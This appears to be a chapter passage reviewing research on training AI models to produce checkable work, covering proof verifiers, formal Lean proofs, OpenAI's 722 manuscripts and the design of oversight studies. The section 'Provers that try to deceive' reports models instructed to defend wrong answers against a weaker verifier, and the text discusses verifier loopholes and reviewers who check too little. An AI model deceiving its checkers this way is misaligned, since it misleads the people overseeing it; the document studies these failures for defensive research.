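### Training a model to mark proofs

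A proof written in ordinary mathematical language has no final answer to compare with a label, but experts can grade it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on expert grades, then used it to reward a model for writing proofs.

Mathematicians marked sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier described any problems it found in a proof and predicted the mark. It received a score of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the mathematician's mark and $s'$ was the verifier's prediction.

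This left a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing an error that wasn't there. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned these scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

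The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's mark for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of its self-assessment. The table shows the reward in four simple cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Model's mark for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
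| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't prove a theorem does better to admit it than to bluff. Admitting a gap is useful in any work that people will have to check, because they then know where to look.

Experts couldn't mark every new proof as the model improved, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They had the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed no reports of a problem, the proof received a mark of 1. Other proofs were sent to experts or left out of the training set. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking, and its marks agreed well with experts' marks in quality checks.

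The final system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Human experts then marked the best proofs and judged that the system had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the highest human score was 90. Because experts marked the proofs, this is strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a model to correct proofs without an answer key for each problem.

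Running 64 checks helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If the verifier misses a certain error 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, the error has about a 0.1% chance of surviving all 64 checks. But an error it never catches will survive any number of checks, so the automatic labels would mark the proof as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept such proofs.

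This training also lacks the weak reader that is central to checkability training. The final model both writes and checks its proofs, so training doesn't specifically reward it for explaining a step that it can follow but a person can't. Policy analysis adds a further difficulty because many of its errors are visible only to someone who knows the facts, whereas experts can mark a proof from the text alone.

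### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Lean kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so it catches errors that the verifier misses. Its result could fill all four roles of a label, but only for the formal statement. People still have to confirm that this statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

Checking the translation can be far less work than reading the proof. In 2026 OpenAI released ten results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each argument. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, someone checking the translation had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. This somewhat understates the work, because the underlying definitions also matter.

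A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. In the days after the release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

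Almost immediately, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. That percentage is weak evidence of the final error rate, because mathematicians couldn't read hundreds of papers in one day and some of the revisions were minor.

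In late November, Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, which implies that the withdrawn manuscripts had no certificate. This supports using formal proof as a reward where available. But a comparison of retractions isn't a controlled test, because mathematicians differed in which kinds of results they checked closely.

When OpenAI released its collection of 722 AI-written math papers, the collection as a whole had not been independently confirmed. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

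The manuscripts also illustrate the difference between a correct argument and one that a person can check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee in The Conversation. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, but found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately if he had been reviewing it for a journal.

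Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the response described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Unless experts establish whether the proof is right, nobody can know whether this was a real error or a false alarm. These are only two anecdotes, but OpenAI seems to accept that the writing needs work. It plans to improve the mathematical exposition in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

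### Correctness, approval and resemblance

The substitutes reward different things, and the table also lists what each one still needs from people or other models.

| Substitute | What it rewards | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or rubric | Approval on each criterion, or correctness where a program can check it | Criteria that cover the serious flaws |
| Majority vote or peer prediction | Resemblance to other answers, or usefulness in predicting them | Models that make different mistakes |
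| Human examples | Resemblance to human work | Thousands of good examples and a separate check for errors |
| Debate | Approval by a judge who hears both sides | A judge who can follow the dispute |
| Trained proof checker | Approval by a model that has learned from expert marks | Expert marks, at least in the early rounds |
| Formal proof | Correctness of the formal statement | Someone to confirm what the statement means |

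Only formal proof and programs that check exact requirements reward correctness directly. In most open-ended tasks they can check only part of an output, but they could be used as a gate, as in VARL. A program could compare every figure in a policy analysis with official records and give a reward of 0 if any figure was wrong. A rubric would then determine the reward for the analyses that passed, so better presentation couldn't compensate for a false figure.

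The analysis that recommended extending the breakfasts would pass such a check if it reported the figures from the pilot schools accurately. The reward would then depend on whether the rubric included a question about how attendance changed in the other schools.

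## What evidence would show success on open-ended tasks

If nobody adds that question to the rubric, training could raise the scores of the model's breakfast analyses while reviewers accept more of the wrong ones. To detect this, an experimenter has to know which outputs are correct and keep that information out of training.

### Answers that only the experimenter has

Experts can supply the answers in an approach called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. A non-expert supervises a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than an expert. The non-expert uses the supervision method being tested, and the expert's judgement serves as the standard. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this to software requirements, measuring how much worse the result is when a non-expert supervises the model than when an expert does.

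Researchers could test checkability training by asking a school governor and a specialist in evaluating school programmes to judge the same analyses of a school breakfast programme, some from a model with the training and some from a model without it. The training has helped if the governor's verdicts are closer to the specialist's for the trained model's analyses than for the other model's.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the correct answers. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that it was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of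 the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers.

Any sandwiching study should compare assisted reviewers with the model alone, because reviewers who defer to a good model will look accurate. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging study from 2022, in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

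A test that takes less work is to train on several labelled subjects and withhold the labels from another. A developer might train on mathematics, physics and programming, then test how well people judge the model's answers about contract law. The developer must use the contract law labels only for this test, not to choose prompts or decide when to stop training. The withheld subject should also resemble open-ended work. Success on physics problems would be weak evidence of success on policy analysis, because physics problems usually supply all the facts. A better choice would be questions about whether a published experiment held up when others repeated it, which require weighing evidence but still have recorded answers.

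Sometimes no expert knows the full answer, but one can still rule out a wrong answer, as a cardiologist might rule out a diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate a model's performance. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model chose the ruled-out option on 5% of the questions, it was probably wrong on about 15%, because each wrong answer had a one in three chance of being ruled out.

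Experimenters can also make wrong outputs by planting flaws in sound ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

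A planted-flaw test of checkability training should include omissions, since the breakfast analysis went wrong by leaving out the other schools. But deleting those figures from a finished analysis would test only the reviewers. To test the model's writing as well, the experimenter could put the figures in an appendix to the model's source material, where they are easy to overlook, and see whether its analysis lets reviewers discover the problem.

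Researchers could also use questions whose answers will only be known later. For example, a model could predict the result of a school trial and defend its prediction to reviewers before anyone has the results. The answer can't leak into the training, but the study takes as long as the trial. Using results that exist but aren't yet public would shorten the wait.

The result of one prediction is weak evidence about the quality of the analysis behind it. Suppose half of a model's analyses are sound, and that the sound ones predict correctly 80% of the time and the unsound ones 50%. Only about 62% of the analyses with correct predictions would be sound. A study would need many questions, and experts would still have to grade the reasoning in some of the analyses.

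### False acceptance, false rejection and the base rate

Besides reporting false acceptance and false rejection separately, a study needs to state the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were correct before anyone reviewed them. If that share is $p$, and reviewers accept a share $a$ of the correct outputs and $f$ of the incorrect ones, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

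Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. The table shows how often an accepted output is correct, and how that would change if training cut the share of incorrect outputs they accept to 15%.

| Outputs that are correct before review | Accepted outputs that are correct, at 20% false acceptance | At 15% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 82% | 86% |
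| 10% | 33% | 40% |

The same reviewers are therefore reliable on easy work, but most of what they accept on very hard work is wrong. Although the training matters most on the very hard work, most of the outputs they accept there would still be wrong.

A poor checker can look good when most of the answers it checks are right. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three recent Claude models review 90 changes to a computer program. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. In 810 reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the right ones. In normal use, by the researchers' count, about 17% of changes that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that rate, 89% of the changes the models accepted would be right, compared with 83% before the review.

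The study's conclusions also depend heavily on the experimenter's answer key. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after collecting their data and revised 11. For 32 of the 55 wrong code changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32 changes, the study no longer supports its two main conclusions about whether more effort improves the reviews. Experimenters should expect labels for policy analysis to be even less certain than these labels for code.

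Reported error rates can be hard to compare because they divide by different totals. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are clearly false. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers with a more structured prompt, its false criticisms fell from 12 to 9, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total criticisms fell from 131 to 69.

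*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 medical claims that an automated verifier had accepted. Five were wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims are wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts, could be much higher, depending on how many claims were wrong to begin with. Assuming the verifier accepted every correct claim, it would have accepted about 8% of the wrong ones if 30% of all claims were wrong, and about 79% if 4% were wrong.

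The cardiology review also suggests a way to save expert time. Accepted claims that a second AI judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for claims chosen at random. An experimenter could check more of the disputed outputs, as long as the final estimate corrects for oversampling them.

### Reviewer time and confidence

Clearer work might help reviewers catch more errors, finish sooner, or both. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of this choice. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it, so the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

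$$1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Let $q$ be the share of drafts with an error, $R$ the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and $c$ the minutes lost later to an error the reviewer misses. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should check each draft for

$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad\text{where } q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking isn't worth the time. If $q$ is above $q^\dagger$, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error is exactly $q^\dagger$, however good the drafts were. A more accurate model would save checking time but wouldn't reduce that share until it was so accurate that checking was no longer worth the time.

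Legibility works differently because it reduces $\kappa$. Suppose 10% of drafts have an error, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. If clearer writing halves that time, the reviewer should check for about eight minutes, and 0.42% will. Real reviewers won't calculate this, but the example shows why a study that measures only time or only errors could miss part of the benefit.

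Reviewers may also save time by checking too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it had the true error rate, but when Lijo gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People might behave differently, but reviewers who trust a model because it writes clearly could make the same mistake. A study in which half the outputs are wrong would probably not reveal this, because its reviewers would expect errors. Some reviewers should therefore review a set of outputs in which errors are rare.

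A study should ask reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict, and report how confident they were in the wrong outputs they accepted. Someone who is 95% sure of a wrong analysis is probably less likely to ask for a second opinion than someone who is only 60% sure. In the test with 106 freelancers, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

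### How many judgements a study needs

The number of judgements depends on how small an improvement the study should be able to detect. If false acceptance falls from $f_1$ to $f_2$, the number of judgements of wrong outputs needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)\big]}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when the training makes none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. $n$ is about 900 for a fall from 20% to 15%, and about 200 for a fall from 20% to 10%.

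The 900 judgements cover only wrong outputs. If half the outputs are correct, each group needs 1,800 judgements, and a comparison of two models needs 3,600. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,200 hours of reviewing. Recchia and colleagues paid at least $17.50 per question. At that rate, the comparison would cost about $63,000, and each additional model would add about $31,500.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, but one careless reviewer can make 20 bad judgements. If each reviewer judges $m$ wrong outputs, and judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of $\rho$, the study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements. With 20 outputs per reviewer and a correlation of only 0.05, the number needed rises from 900 to about 1,750.

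Experts' mistakes make the problem worse. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper had one right decision, and the committees erred independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 15% of the time. If expert labels were wrong that often and half the outputs were correct, a true fall in false acceptance from 20% to 15% would be measured as a fall from about 30% to 26%, and detecting it would take about 1,700 independent judgements per group.

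Having two or three experts grade each output would reduce these mistakes. Experts could also judge individual points instead of whole documents. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists did this with AI-written reviews of research papers. But several judgements about one document are unlikely to be independent.

### Models to compare

Reviewers should judge outputs from at least four models without knowing which model wrote each one. These include the model trained for checkability and the same model before that training. Without the earlier version, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the training improved anything or the model already wrote that way.

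The third is a model trained only for correctness, for as long as the first. This comparison shows how much of any difference comes from checkability training and how much from extra practice at the tasks.

For the fourth, an editor model rewrites the correctness-only model's outputs with short sentences, numbered steps and a clear conclusion, but adds no claims or evidence. This control tests whether checkability training only teaches a model to look clear. Restyling might lead reviewers to accept more outputs, whether right or wrong. If the training does more than improve presentation, reviewers should accept fewer wrong outputs from the trained model than from the editor. If reviewers judge both sets of outputs equally well, a developer could skip the training and use an editor.

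The models will also get different tasks wrong. A more accurate model makes fewer and probably subtler errors, so reviewers could accept a larger share of its wrong outputs even if its writing had become clearer. The experimenter should compare how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, both across all errors and on just the tasks that every model got wrong. Some reviewers should see only the conclusions, because arguments make a conclusion checkable only if they help people judge it.

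### Provers that try to deceive

Reviewers might catch most honest mistakes but still be easy to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports two tests of this using only language models. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The researchers gave the prover the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier didn't know this, but it could challenge the prover's argument over several rounds.

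The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6.1%. In the second test, the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and that the prover should maintain a convincing defence. The verifier then accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

These rates look low, but the verifier was no better at catching honest mistakes. When the same prover answered honestly, it got 47 questions wrong at first, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers (15%) unchanged. The honest mistakes probably came on harder questions, where the verifier was also weaker, whereas the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too. A deception test should therefore report separate results for questions the prover can't solve. The verifier also did not accept a third of the honest prover's right answers as first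 given, so some of its resistance to deception may have been a general reluctance to accept answers.

On a harder set of 513 questions, the same pair did much worse. The verifier accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. About 19% of all first answers were right, compared with 15% of those it accepted, so its acceptance did not help identify right answers.

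These tests provide little evidence about how checkability training would perform. The provers were following instructions, and a prover trained against the verifier might find weaknesses that they didn't. The questions were also multiple-choice, and no people took part.

The paper proposes a human study comparing three procedures that take the same total time: one review of a whole argument, a series of smaller checks on fixed evidence, and the same checks with evidence supplied on request. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. In the paper's worked example, which assumes particular rates of human error, replacing one complete check with five smaller ones lowers the upper limit on the acceptance rate for false claims from 6.2% to 3.3%. It also lowers the guaranteed minimum acceptance rate for true claims from 93.8% to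 91.1%.

### Experts judging open-ended work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing AI on research itself. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write its own paper. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results. Because the originals weren't public, the agents couldn't have memorized the findings.

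The experts confidently rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They scored the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even though the team had asked the agents to write more accessibly. One expert objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. Someone who had spent months on the question could see that the conclusion didn't follow, but a less specialised reader might not.

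The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the experts. But Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish how accurate it was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The method could become a good test of legibility if the sample included both sound and unsound papers. Readers with general training would judge each paper in a few hours, and the experimenter would compare their verdicts with the specialists'. The specialists should not know which papers came from a model, since they may judge AI work more harshly or prefer the approach they took themselves. Two papers are far too few, and few specialists know a question this well.

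Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted flaws in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. Twelve reviewers with teaching experience scored the videos on ten qualities, first alone and then after seeing the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been altered.

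The reviewers' agreement ratings separated 26 altered scores from 80 sound ones with an AUC of 0.77. Reviewers tended to agree less with the altered scores, but their ratings were far from reliable for telling the two apart.

Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, they had a known answer on a task where quality is partly a matter of judgement. A test of training for checkable answers needs this too. But they excluded errors that reviewers couldn't verify from the video alone, so the experiment doesn't cover mistakes like the false claim in the breakfast analysis.

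### Results that would support or undermine the method

The following results would support using checkability training on open-ended tasks, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. Reviewers say that the outputs are clearer, or a language model scores them more highly. Restyling could achieve the same.
2. Reviewers judge outputs more accurately in a withheld subject that resembles the training subjects, such as physics after mathematics.
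3. In a withheld subject that depends on outside facts, such as law, reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones or taking longer. They do better than with any of the three comparison models.
4. The improvement extends to omissions and false premises, and persists when errors are rare enough that reviewers don't expect them.
5. Reviewers still accept fewer wrong outputs when the experimenter trains a separate prover to deceive them.
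6. Another team repeats the training with different models and gets similar results on plans and analyses that experts grade blind or later events settle.

Other results would count against it:

- Reviewers accept more wrong outputs after the training, or become more confident in the wrong ones they accept. This would be the most serious failure, because the training would be making people easier to mislead.
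- Reviewers do equally well with the restyled outputs, which would mean that the training adds nothing to ordinary editing.
- False acceptance falls only because reviewers reject more of everything.
- Reviewers catch more mistakes in calculation but miss more omissions.
- The sneaky prover's skill at hiding errors carries over to new subjects better than the helpful prover's clarity does.

A small study that finds no improvement would be only weak evidence that there was none. With 100 wrong outputs per group, it would miss a real fall in false acceptance from 20% to 15% about 85% of the time.
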